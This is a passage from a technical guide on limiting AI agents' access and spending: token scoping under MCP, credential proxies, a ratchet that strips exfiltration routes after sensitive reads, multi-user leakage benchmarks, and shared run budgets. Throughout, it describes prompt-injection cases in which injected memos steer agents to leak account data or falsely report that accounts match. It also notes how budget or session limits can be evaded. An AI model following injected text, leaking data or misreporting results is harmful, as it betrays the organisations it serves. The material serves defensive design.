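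The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the messages between an agent's software and its connectors. Its *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current access rules, which are optional and apply to connectors that communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A connector that runs as a local program and exchanges messages directly with the agent's software gets its credentials from its environment instead, so a company that uses a local accounting connector can't assume that the rules protect it.

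Where the rules apply, each token is for one named server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject tokens issued for other servers and forbids it from passing the agent's token to another service. If the accounting connector calls the accounting vendor's interface, it needs a second token from the vendor. This prevents one stolen token from working at every service in the chain. But the second token may allow much broader access than the run's token, and the harness can't narrow it. A mistake in the connector could then expose records that the run's token never covered.

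The rules let access grow as the agent works. If a token lacks a permission, the server refuses the request and names what is missing. The agent's software should then request a new token that combines the permissions it asked for before with the missing ones, so that it doesn't lose any it still needs. This suits a person at a screen who can consent to each addition. In the reminder job, nobody is there at night, and the run has a ceiling. Silverlock applies the ceiling to these requests as well:

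allowed = (old ∪ requested) ∩ C

Suppose the run may send mail, but the mail server also requires permission to read it. The union contains both permissions, but the ceiling C contains only sending, so the harness should stop instead of requesting more. The rules recommend that software acting for a user request the missing permission, but they also allow it to handle the refusal in another appropriate way.

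The first request for a token also needs care, because the agent's software requests every permission the server lists if the server doesn't specify which ones an operation needs. The Model Context Protocol guidance justifies this by saying that general-purpose software seldom knows which permissions to choose, while the authorization server and the user can decide. This reasoning doesn't apply to a scoped job, because its template already lists what the run needs.

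MCP does not define a policy for individual tools or their arguments. A server can require a different permission for a $700 credit note than for a $300 one, but its developer has to write that rule. According to the guidance, it is a mistake to rely on the permissions in a token without further checks on the server. In the reminder job, the harness or the accounting connector has to enforce the $500 limit.

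The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires HTTP requests to name the tool in a header, and lets developers copy tool arguments into headers too. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its connectors, previously had to parse the request body to find the tool. A gateway can now refuse "search mailbox" and allow "send reminder" by reading one line. The header still has to be checked against the body, because the connector might otherwise run a tool the gateway never approved.

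### Keeping tokens where the model cannot read them

An attacker who steals a ten-minute token can still use it until it expires. A credential proxy keeps the token from the model by adding it to each request only after the request has left the agent's code.

However, hiding a credential from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the proxy attached the agent service's broad key to every request, the agent could use all of that key's permissions without reading it. NVIDIA therefore combines its proxy with runtime credentials that change for each sandbox or each call. If a token requires proof that the sender holds a key, the proxy or the harness must also hold that key and sign each request, because the proof depends on the request's method and address.

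The extra work depends on how many systems the company connects. NVIDIA's reference design includes the proxy but not the adapters for individual providers, which have to be integrated separately. The reminder job needs only two adapters, while a general office assistant might need dozens.

### Why separate limits miss a dangerous combination

An injected comment could make the reminder agent copy every overdue invoice into an email to one customer. The accounting system would receive a request to read invoices, and the mail provider would receive a request to send a message. Each token would permit its request, and neither provider would have the information to recognize the leak. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main gaps in current agent authorization are limits on the combined effect of several calls and enforcement while the agent runs.

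The harness handles both requests, so it can take their order into account. It lets the run keep both connectors until the run reads sensitive data, then removes any connector that could send that data out.

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because, within a run, access can only shrink. The company decides in advance which reads are sensitive and what access each one removes, so the model has no part in the decision. Removing access to outside destinations is the obvious choice, but a policy could also narrow the database queries the agent may make next.

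### The reconciliation example step by step

Silverlock's nightly finance task, which checks a payment processor's report against two accounting ledgers, shows the tokens, the harness and the ratchet working together.

Before the agent starts, the access engine sets maximum permissions that expire after ten minutes. They cover the processor's report, the two accounting ledgers, opening support cases with the processor, and sending one fixed-format summary to the finance team's channel. The engine also fixes the tenant and the summary's recipient. The identity broker then exchanges the service's broad identity for a token that grants no more than these permissions and is tied to a key that the harness holds. The model gets neither the key nor any general tool for sending messages or web requests.

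The agent requests the report, and the processor returns it to the harness. Because the policy classifies the report as protected, the harness withholds it from the model while the ratchet removes access to the processor, including the support operation. Only the two accounting ledgers and the summary remain accessible.

Every enforcement point must adopt the new limits before the harness releases the report to the model. The access engine stops using the old limits, the harness cancels leftover work, and the network closes affected connections. Otherwise, a sub-agent with an open connection to the processor could send out part of the report before the restriction reached it. If any component fails to confirm the change in time, the model never receives the report. For streamed data, the harness applies the restriction before the stream begins. If the harness has to examine the content to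 determine whether it is sensitive, it stores the whole stream until it has classified it.

The agent then reads the accounting ledgers, including the injected memo. It tries to send the full account history in a support case, and the harness blocks it. If the agent tried to connect to the processor directly, the network would block that too. A log outside the model records the blocked attempts.

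To post its final summary, the agent first submits the result to a trusted program, which accepts only a reconciliation status and numerical totals, within a size limit and with no free text. The program stores the result and returns an identifier that works only for this task and tenant. The agent can give the harness only that identifier, and the harness posts the stored result to the fixed channel. The attacker therefore can't use the summary to send out a paragraph of account history.

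### What the design does not prevent

Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that has been compromised, an output format that allows too much, or a path that the harness and network don't control. Even a numerical field can allow too much, because a memo containing injected instructions could make the agent enter a nine-digit account number as a total in cents. The trusted program could prevent this by calculating the totals itself instead of accepting the model's figures.

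The agent could also be wrong without leaking anything. A memo could lead it to report that the accounts match when they don't, and the false status would still fit the format. The design limits where data can go, but someone still has to check that the reconciliation is right.

The restriction also hinders legitimate work. The agent would often discover an exception by reading the report, after which it could not open a support case. Opening one would require a newly authorized task. That task would normally face the same restriction if it received the report, so a person might have to prepare a short description that is safe to send. Silverlock predicts that broad policies will block some harmless actions. The example is a worked design rather than a trial, so it does not measure how often this would happen.

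The reminder job can't close its mail connector after reading invoices, because it still has to send the reminders. It could use the fixed format, though. The mail connector would offer one operation that takes an invoice number and a choice of a polite or firm reminder. A program would fill in the amount, due date and address from the accounting ledger. The agent could still choose the wrong invoice or tone, but it could no longer invent a claim or paste in the customer list. Messages could no longer respond to a customer's particular situation, which seems a small loss for routine reminders.

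### How OpenAI's workspace agents compare

Some commercial products already offer several of these controls. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of April, covers agents that an organization builds in ChatGPT and can run on a schedule. Administrators decide which apps (OpenAI's name for connectors) the workspace may use and which actions those apps offer. The connected system's own permissions still apply, so an agent using an employee's account can't open a document that the employee can't. Actions that change something need a person's approval by default.

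An agent's builder can relax that default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Never ask" as an option for some apps, along with custom settings for particular actions. The reminder job would need such a setting, since nobody is available at night to approve nine emails. The finance team could allow the agent to send reminders without approval and still require it for credit notes.

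A builder can also restrict an action's arguments. The builder describes the restriction in ordinary words, the software generates a rule, and the builder reviews it before it takes effect. OpenAI's examples include sending email only to one domain and reading only one document. These values are fixed, but the reminder job's recipients depend on which invoices are overdue that night, so a program would have to look them up or someone would have to keep a list current.

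The restrictions apply to the agent's requests, not the results. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A permitted search can still return a message that contains the word. A team that wants to keep certain messages from the agent has to restrict them at the source.

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates who may use an app from what the app may do and when it must ask permission. The provider must also grant access, and that grant can be very broad. One request for Microsoft permissions may cover several apps, and Microsoft's final consent screen lets the administrator accept or cancel the whole request but not remove single items. Accepting the request does not switch on any actions in ChatGPT, so the action settings can still keep an agent's access narrower than the grant.

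In ordinary chats, the workspace's settings determine when ChatGPT must ask before using an app, but a workspace agent follows its builder's settings. An administrator who chose "Always ask" for the mail app could therefore still have an agent that sends mail without asking.

For some apps, these controls together can set limits at all five levels in the table. They apply to every run of an agent, but a team can approximate per-job scoping by building a separate agent for each job. If an agent uses a shared account, everyone who can run the agent can reach that account's data through it, so the account needs narrow permissions of its own.

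### Trusting a connector and trusting its data

A thoroughly reviewed connector can still deliver hostile text, because the review covers how the software handles data, not what other people write in that data. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project's description file into the model's context. If a stranger has put instructions in the file, the connector delivers them to the model, as it was designed to. The reminder job's accounting connector would also pass along any instructions in a customer's comment.

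Anthropic therefore uses a classifier, which can be a small, fast model, to inspect what tools return before the agent's model reads it. This slows the agent and misses some attacks. But checking afterwards would reveal little, because a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorized request that worked.

Approval of a remote connector can also go out of date, because the connector runs on someone else's servers and its operator can change it at any time. With a locally installed connector, a company can read the code and keep using the version it reviewed. OpenAI lets administrators choose in advance whether to turn on an app's new actions automatically, turn on only the read-only ones, or leave them all off. The reminder job's harness refuses new operations whatever the setting, because the template doesn't name them.

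A change to an existing operation is harder to catch. Suppose the finance team chose an accounting connector that leaves out customers' comments, and an update later adds them to the invoice results. The operation's name and required permission haven't changed, so the harness still allows it, and outsiders' text reaches the model again. The harness could prevent this by passing on only the fields that the template lists, such as the amount and due date.

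The company can't detect whether the connector's operator has started copying invoices on its own servers. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote connectors on fake data first, but a clean trial shows only how the connector behaved that day. OpenAI doesn't verify the custom apps that customers add. The finance team's strongest protection is to limit the operator's access at the accounting vendor. Without access to payroll and payments, the operator can't copy salary records or pay a supplier, whatever changes on its servers.

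## Jobs that serve several people or teams

The reminder job works for one finance team, on the finance manager's authority. Many companies also want agents that anyone in a department can ask questions, often in a shared chat channel. These users may have different permissions, so the agent's scope has to specify whose permissions it uses and what it may tell each person.

### Whose account the agent uses

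An agent accesses another system through an account on that system. The account may belong to the person making the request or to the person who built the agent. It may also be a service account, which the company creates for software, or an identity that belongs to this agent alone.

| Account | What people can reach through it | What the other system's log usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's | Only what the asker could already reach | That an agent acted, not the person |
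| The builder's | Whatever the builder's connection allows | Who asked |
| A service account | Whatever the company gave the account, the same for every asker | Who asked, and which agent acted if several share the account |
| The agent's own identity | Whatever the company gave this agent, the same for every asker | Who asked |

Reading records through the account of the person asking is safest. But each person then has to sign in, and some jobs exist to give people a limited result from records they aren't allowed to browse. For example, a support clerk with no access to the accounting ledger might still need to know whether a customer has paid.

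OpenAI lets the builder of a workspace agent choose, for each app, whether everyone signs in separately (an "end-user account") or uses one shared connection (an "agent-owned account"). The shared connection can be the builder's personal account, but OpenAI warns that other people may then read data and take actions as the builder. It recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs.

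Agents in Slack have to rely on shared connections because, according to OpenAI, Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. Channel membership then largely determines who can access the data. OpenAI also keeps one memory for each Slack channel, but one for each user in ChatGPT. Someone who joins a channel in June could therefore receive an answer based on what the agent learned there in March.

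UiPath's *Licensing*, part of a business automation platform's documentation, requires a company to assign an "unattended robot identity" to a shared folder before agents run from it. Such an identity keeps working when the agent's builder leaves the company, and its permissions don't have to match any employee's. A company that scopes by job would do better with a folder for each job, so that agents for different jobs don't share permissions.

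The reminder job's ceiling limits what the run can do, but not who may question the agent about it afterwards.

### The confused deputy

A program that acts for other people can use its own permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do. Hardy (1988) gives a "nearly true" example in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered a compiler that let customers name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so it had permission to write files in its own directory, where the billing records were also kept. A customer who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

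Hardy thinks the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Tymshare first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

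A shared agent with a service account is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Suppose Bob can't open the revenue folder but the agent's account can. If Bob asks for a summary, the agent reads the folder and tells him what is in it. This can happen without injected text or malice. Under Hardy's approach, the harness would open the folder with Bob's permission, so the request would fail. Surapani and colleagues found that some agent designs pass narrowed references in this way, but none of the frameworks they reviewed does so consistently for everyone involved.

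A language model reads everything in one context, so even with capabilities, any sentence it writes may draw on all of it. Tymshare didn't have this problem because its compiler could keep its statistics and a customer's output in separate files.

### When Alice may see the revenue and Bob may not

Silverlock describes an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. Suppose Alice asks it to summarize a discussion about hiring, and the agent consults a revenue report. In the summary, it writes that hiring will stop until spring because revenue in the north fell by 12%. Bob then asks why his team can't fill a vacancy. If the agent answers from the summary, it leaks revenue data. Removing the figure doesn't help much, since "business in the north is poor" still reveals the finding.

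The company could restrict the agent to what both people may see:

allowed = A ∩ B

Here, A is what Alice may see and B is what Bob may see. The agent can no longer leak the revenue report to Bob, but it can't use the report for Alice either. The loss grows with the size of the group. If each of ten people could read 90% of the documents, and the gaps in their access were independent, only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the documents would be readable by all ten. Real permissions overlap more than this, but adding one intern could still remove most of what the agent can use.

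*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, calls this kind of rule "all-of" authority and makes it the default. It suits a purchase that the requester, the manager and the finance department must all authorize. "Any-of" authority lets one qualified person, such as a senior clinician in an emergency, authorize an action. An "any-of" rule for reading would give Bob access to everything Alice can see.

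Stored answers can cause a leak even if the agent handles Bob's permissions correctly. To save money, the software might keep Alice's summary and return it when Bob asks the same question. Bob would then receive an answer based on Alice's access, without the model running at all. Silverlock treats this reuse as an authorization bug. The software has to store the permissions behind each answer and compare them with the reader's current permissions, even when the reader is Alice, because she may have lost access since.

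*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats permission to read a document and permission to share it as separate. Suppose Alice is allowed to read a revenue report and asks the agent to post the figures in a channel that Bob reads. The agent can legitimately read the report for her, but she might not have permission to share the figures with Bob.

### How often models disclose too much

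*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents pass on information that a recipient should not get. In each of 125 synthetic cases, an employee asks an agent to send something to a colleague, a superior, a subordinate or an outsider. The agent searches simulated email, chats and other office tools, where it normally finds four facts that the recipient needs and four that would be inappropriate to share. A violation occurs when the agent shares at least one of the inappropriate facts, and leakage is the proportion of them that it shares.

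| Model | Violations | Leakage | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

Grok-3 had the most violations of the nine models and DeepSeek-R1 the fewest, but DeepSeek-R1 was so cautious that it left out nearly half of what recipients needed. Models that conveyed more useful facts generally also leaked more. Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violation rate to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts it conveyed also fell to 81.0%. When users listed relevant sources without first removing sensitive ones, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled.

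All nine models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The true rates for those models were probably somewhat higher, because another model judged whether each fact had leaked, and 38 of its 43 disagreements with a human majority were leaks it had missed. Each case also has only one user, so the benchmark measures Alice's risk of oversharing but not what happens when she and Bob use the same agent.

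*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested shared agents directly. The study first appeared in March, and its revised version covers 26 models. In its 216 access-control scenarios, a model holds a protected resource, such as salary data, and a list of the people who may have it. Simulated users then question the model for up to ten rounds, sometimes falsely claiming authorization, pressing for a quick answer or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorized users who get what they asked for.

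| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but failed about two in five authorized users. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, did well on both measures. Long conversations were riskier than short ones for several models. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A company that tests only single questions would therefore overestimate the model's safety.

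Yang and colleagues also repeated the scenarios with one user at a time on four models. All four served authorized users better, and GPT-5.2's utility rose by 39.2 points. But GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing when several users shared a conversation, leaked the secret in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, because the secret was still in its context. Private conversations therefore don't protect data if the model's context still includes other users' secrets.

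People who share an agent may also give it conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues told models how much authority each user had and asked them to follow the user with the most. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of the requirements when the users agreed and 86.8% when their instructions conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points when people with junior titles had the most authority, so it seems to have relied partly on titles. If only the finance manager may change the reminder job, the harness should check who is asking.

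These scenarios are also synthetic, and they are easier than Alice and Bob's case in one respect, because the model receives a list of who may have the secret. No such list exists for a sentence in a summary. The scoring mainly checks for exact strings, such as passwords, so it could miss a paraphrase. Both studies also let the model decide what to share, so their failure rates don't apply to systems that keep forbidden data out of the model's context.

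### Keeping people's data apart

One way to do that is to give each person a separate run. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), each user has a separate context, memory and set of tool results, so nothing one user does can affect another's work. However, the agent can't combine what different people tell it, and the company pays for the same work several times. A customer could also receive three reminders if three people each started a reminder run.

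Silverlock also suggests labelling each document, tool result and stored answer with its source and who may see it. Software would check the label against the current reader's permissions before the data enters the context, and again before the agent sends an answer. But nobody can reliably trace which inputs influenced a sentence the model writes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), software can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. If the agent has read the revenue report, Bob can't see even its answer about holiday dates.

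Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies labels to what an agent remembers from conversations. Each item's audience, A, is the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it. The item may enter the context only if everyone now present, V, belongs to that audience:

V ⊆ A

A summary of several items may be shown only to people who are allowed to see all of them. If the agent combines something it heard from Alice, Bob and Carol with something it heard from Alice and Carol, Bob may not see the result. If the software can't identify someone present, it uses only public items. Bob can still privately recall what he heard in a group, which he couldn't do if the agent kept a separate memory for each person.

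In a test on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories, Liu's system put no forbidden items in any of 200,000 contexts, while a search that ignored audiences put them in 82% of its contexts. The rule itself keeps forbidden items out as long as the software identifies people correctly and checks every route into the context, so the results on usefulness are more informative. Liu's system found more of the permitted evidence than the unrestricted search, where forbidden items took up places among the top five results.

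Liu designed the system for a personal agent whose owner is allowed to see everything, but a team's agent may have no such owner. The labels also reflect who was in a conversation, not who is allowed to open a record in the accounting ledger. They don't control what the agent does.

### Whether anyone has solved it

Silverlock is "not comfortable saying" that a company can build end-to-end access control for shared agents today. Existing standards can record who delegated authority to whom, but they don't carry each item's permissions through retrieval, the model's context, stored answers and delivery. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does. *Access Control for Agentic AI*, published three months later, also found strong solutions to parts of the problem but no system that covers all of them.

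Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) are more optimistic, promising "unbreakable permission boundaries" in *Harness-MU*. Their harness fixes everyone's permissions before any model runs and gives each person a separate worker, which receives only information filtered for that person. An ordinary program then checks each reply and replaces it with a refusal if it contains a forbidden string. In tests with four models on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the harness preserved privacy under every access-control attack. Utility was also 0.28 to 0.39 higher with the harness than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

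That is good evidence that a company can protect known secrets without making the agent less useful. It doesn't answer Silverlock's objection, because the benchmark's access-control scenarios don't include stored answers or summaries that combine several people's sources. A string check would catch a password, but probably not a remark that business in the north is poor. Silverlock's caution still seems right for a general assistant that a whole department shares, but a job with a known audience and a fixed output can avoid most of the problem.

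### The sales team asks to see the results

Suppose the sales team wants to know which customers the reminder job has contacted, so that nobody calls a customer about a new order just after a demand for payment. Suppose also that salespeople are allowed to see their own customers' names and addresses, but not invoices or credit notes.

Adding the agent to a channel that both teams use would be quickest, but it would then answer salespeople with the finance team's access, much as the compiler used its own access on behalf of Tymshare's customer. Limiting the run to what both teams may see would remove "invoices" from its ceiling, so the agent could no longer find out who is late paying. A separate run on a salesperson's authority would fail for the same reason.

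The finance team could instead leave the run as it is and add a report. After the reminders go out, an ordinary program would write a list of customers' names and reminder dates, with no amounts and no text from the model. The finance team has to agree to this, because even a name on the list reveals that a customer pays late. Under Liu's rules, only people allowed to see the invoices could see the list, and each exception would cover only one night's list, so someone would have to grant a new one every night. A standing exception for the fixed format is more practical because the finance team can review it once. The template can name the sales team as a recipient of that report only.

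The software that displays the list should show salespeople only their own customers, and should check which customers are theirs each time they open the list. If a customer moves from one salesperson to another on Wednesday, the new salesperson should then see that customer in Tuesday's list, and the previous one should not.

Salespeople who want to ask questions could have a second agent, with its own template and access only to the list. It could tell them when a customer last received a reminder. It couldn't reveal why the customer got a $500 credit note, because it wouldn't have access to that information, so the salesperson would have to call someone in finance.

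## Budgets counted for the whole run

A run can stay within every permission in its scope and still cost too much. Suppose the accounting connector returns a garbled list of invoices one night. The reminder agent keeps requesting the list and getting garbled results, and each attempt costs a few cents in model calls. No single call looks wrong, but after several hundred the run has cost more than the reminders are worth. To prevent this, something has to add up the cost of the calls and intervene while the run is still going.

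### Why a monthly cap comes too late

Many companies rely on a monthly cap for a team or an API key, the credential software uses to pay for model calls. Microsoft, which described a cost-control system called TokenOps in August 2026, objects that such a cap acts on a total that nobody knows until the overspending run has finished. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* describes a similar limitation in the company's own cloud budgets, which use billing data and so can alert an owner or open a ticket but can't stop spending instantly.

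Some gateways check a spending cap before each request, which stops a runaway run only after it has used up whatever the team had left. If the reminder job's only limit were $300 a month, a faulty run on the first night could spend all of it and block the month's other runs. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, which documents a gateway for many model providers, suggests adding a daily limit so that one bad day can't exhaust the month's budget. But all of that day's runs still share the daily limit. The gateway also counts spending by key or team, so its totals may not match what a single run spent, since a run may use several keys or share a key with other runs.

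*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code. Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but only after someone had been charged. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

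### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Microsoft gives the cost of a run as

cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

calls = loop depth × fan-out

Loop depth is the number of steps an agent takes one after another, and fan-out is the number of sub-agents working in parallel. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and output $25, and each call reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000. A call costs $0.10 + $0.05 = $0.15, so one agent taking ten steps costs $1.50. If eight sub-agents take ten steps each, they make 80 calls in total and cost $12, which is the reminder run's whole budget. One retry per step would double this to $24.

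Longer loops also make each call more expensive, because the agent's software normally resends the conversation so far with every request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, ten steps use 110,000 input tokens in total and twenty steps use 420,000. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes almost four times as much input, although discounts for repeated text reduce the extra cost.

A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on money, since one step can cost many times as much as another. Microsoft cites research in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question, with no gain in accuracy. In Khan's tests, runs limited by steps or turns cost up to about 14 times a dollar cap of roughly half a cent. Token limits track spending more closely, but the same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models.

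The formula also omits charges that don't depend on tokens. Anthropic's *Session budgets* adds $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 for each hour a session runs.

### One ledger for every agent in the run

TokenOps gives each run an identifier, which every call in the run carries, even if a different program makes the call. A wrapper around the model connection checks the run's spending before each call and afterwards records the actual cost in the run's ledger. Every agent in the run has to use the same ledger.

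Microsoft learned from its first bug that a budget has to be counted across the whole run. In its test, a research agent searched the web and passed its findings to a summarizer that ran as a separate process. Both carried the same run identifier, but each counted its own spending in memory, starting from zero. A $2 limit therefore allowed each of them to spend $2, and every test passed. Microsoft then moved the count into a shared ledger. Now, if the research agent spends $1.90 and the summarizer's next call could cost $0.25, TokenOps can refuse the call before the summarizer spends anything.

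According to *Budget*, agents in Docker's software that name the same budget share it instead of each receiving a copy. In one example, two agents can spend no more than $0.03 between them. Docker does this because a run could otherwise multiply its allowance by starting more sub-agents. The amount spent also carries over from one message to the next, so a user can't renew the budget by sending another message.

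LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes per-session caps that work only if each call includes a session identifier, and the gateway can refuse calls without one. The caller supplies this identifier. If the agent's own code supplied it, the code could use a new identifier for every call and never reach the cap, so the harness should attach it instead.

LiteLLM also discards a session's spending count after one hour by default. A reminder run that waited overnight for an approval could resume with a full $12 to spend. The finance team would have to keep the count for as long as the run can last, including its 72 hours of waiting.

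A ledger can understate spending when a model's price is missing. Docker counts a model with no known price as free and displays a warning, whereas Anthropic won't start a budgeted session that uses such a model. Anthropic's approach suits the reminder job better because nobody would read the warning at night.

### Steering before halting

When a run has spent about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model, trims the prompt and can tell the agent to answer from what it already has. Before each call, it also calculates the call's maximum cost. If that exceeds the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted output or halts the run. It always halts the run at the cap, and an operator has to resume it. Microsoft treats halting as the last resort because stopping a legitimate run causes an outage of its own.

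The system has ten policies. One sets the overall ceiling, and the other nine control the parts of the cost formula. One of the nine limits the number of calls in progress at once, and another keeps oversized tool results out of the conversation. A third detects stalled loops by checking for the same action producing the same result. It adds a correction to the conversation and halts the run if the repetition continues. The policies are fixed rules that don't use a model, because Microsoft doesn't want an agent deciding whether to stop itself.

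Microsoft provoked a runaway by giving the research agent real search results with text cut off and prices masked. The agent couldn't finish, so it kept searching. TokenOps first switched it to a cheaper model and told it to answer, then limited its output length, and finally stopped it at the cap.

In 27 scored trials with two existing agent programs, the mean cost of a run fell from $0.068 without TokenOps to $0.014 with it, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft both built the system and ran the trials. Because the sample is small, the true rate of finishing within the cap could plausibly be about 48% to 81% without TokenOps and about 82% to 99% with it. The comparison runs had no cost control, so the trials don't show how much steering adds to a hard cap alone. The runs also cost only a few cents each, and a run with a $12 budget may behave differently.

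An agent may finish under its cap with a wrong answer, for example after moving to a cheaper model and answering from masked prices. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps controls only cost and that judging correctness would require a model. TokenOps keeps models out of enforcement.

Steering can also weaken a job's defenses. Models differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection, so switching models partway through the reminder run could leave a less resistant one reading customers' comments. The template should list the models a run may switch to, and the team should test each one.

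### Reserving money before spending it

Even a shared ledger can fail if several sub-agents check it at once. Suppose the reminder run has spent $11.40 of its $12, and five sub-agents each want to make a call that could cost up to $0.40. If each checks its own copy of the total, it finds $0.60 left and goes ahead. All five calls pass, and the run can reach

$11.40 + 5 × $0.40 = $13.40

Reading the shared ledger directly doesn't fix this. If all five sub-agents read it before any of them has recorded a cost, each still finds $0.60.

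To prevent this, each sub-agent reserves the maximum cost of its call before making it. The ledger checks the balance and records the reservation in a single step, so no other sub-agent can act in between. The first reservation raises the total to $11.80. The ledger rejects the second because it would raise the total to $12.20. When the call finishes, the ledger replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

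| How the sub-agents share the last $0.60 | Calls that start at once | Most the run can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Each checks the total but reserves nothing | Five | $13.40 |
| Each must reserve $0.40 from the shared ledger | One | $11.80 |
| Each receives an equal share of $0.12 | None | $11.40 |

The equal split is safe but wastes money that one of the sub-agents could have used. Reservations work better if the refused sub-agents wait. If each call ends up costing $0.10, the first brings the total to $11.50, and a second sub-agent can then reserve its $0.40. A third can follow, bringing the total to $11.70. The other two can't start, because reserving another $0.40 would exceed the limit.

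Khan tested the same problem with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Without a lock on the shared count, all three passed the check and spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock and reservations, only one passed, and no trial exceeded the budget. The model's settings made the trials nearly identical, so the results show how the error happens but not how often it would occur in practice.

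Anthropic checks a session's total before each model request but lets requests already in progress finish, so the session can exceed its budget by one request per thread (one agent's line of work). In Anthropic's demonstration, a run capped at $0.10 paused at $0.12. Five threads in the position of the example's sub-agents could still reach $13.40. LiteLLM instead reserves each request's estimated maximum cost by default, and warns that concurrent requests can exceed the budget if an administrator turns this off.

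### What strict checking costs

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it holds back money that the call probably won't use. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with a $0.05 cap, it served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest, although it had spent only $0.0404. At the average cost per task, the unspent money would have paid for about five more.

Asking the provider for an exact count of the input tokens nearly eliminated this waste, but it added 939 to 1,749 milliseconds to each call. Over the 80 calls in the earlier example, this would add 75 to 140 seconds of delay in total, though much of it would overlap for sub-agents running in parallel.

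Reading the ledger takes time as well. Within a single process, the check is practically instant because the count is in memory. Across processes, Microsoft notes, a strict check adds one trip over the network to every call. TokenOps avoids this delay by default by reading a local copy and updating the shared ledger just after the call. The copy can be briefly out of date, and during that time several sub-agents can all pass the check. A company that needs a firm limit has to choose the strict check.

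*APEX* (2026) gives a rough idea of the delay. In its test system, where agents pay for online services, a normal request took 86.9 milliseconds on average with the spending policy and 8.0 without it. An extra 79 milliseconds on each of 80 sequential calls would add about six seconds. The finance team wouldn't notice that at night, but a person waiting for each reply in a chat might.

Reservations have two further weak points. Some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, so a call can cost more than its supposed maximum. Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit for these models. A reservation can also outlast its call, for example if the software crashes before reporting the cost. LiteLLM acknowledges that leftover reservations can block requests that the budget should have covered.

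The company must also decide what happens when the ledger is unavailable. In LiteLLM's strict mode, the gateway rejects a request if it can't verify the spending. But if an administrator sets an overall budget without connecting a database, the gateway logs one warning at startup and then serves requests past the limit. The administrator could easily believe that the cap is in force.

### Run, job and team budgets

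A run's budget sits inside larger ones. Suppose the finance team adds a second job and allows the reminder job $240 of the team's $300 a month. Late in the month, a reminder run has spent $5 of its $12, the job has spent $236 and the team has spent $270. The next call may reserve no more than the smallest remaining amount:

min($12 − $5, $240 − $236, $300 − $270) = $4

The harness has to record the reservation at all three levels. If only the run's own ledger recorded it, a second reminder run started by hand could reserve the same $4 of the job's money. Microsoft's gateways have a similar weakness. Each keeps its own counter, so a team whose runs pass through two of them could in principle use its quota twice.

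Products don't always enforce every level. When an agent runs on a schedule, Anthropic copies the cap to each new run but doesn't limit the total. Thirty runs of the reminder job, each capped at $12, could cost up to $360. For a key that belongs to a team, LiteLLM enforces the team's budget and any limit for that team member, but not the key owner's personal budget. Someone with a $50 personal limit could exceed it through a team key.

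Money left in a budget doesn't give a run more permissions. *Agent libOS* requires both a sufficient budget and separate authority for every operation. The reminder run can't email a new address even if it has $4 left.

### Counting emails and credits

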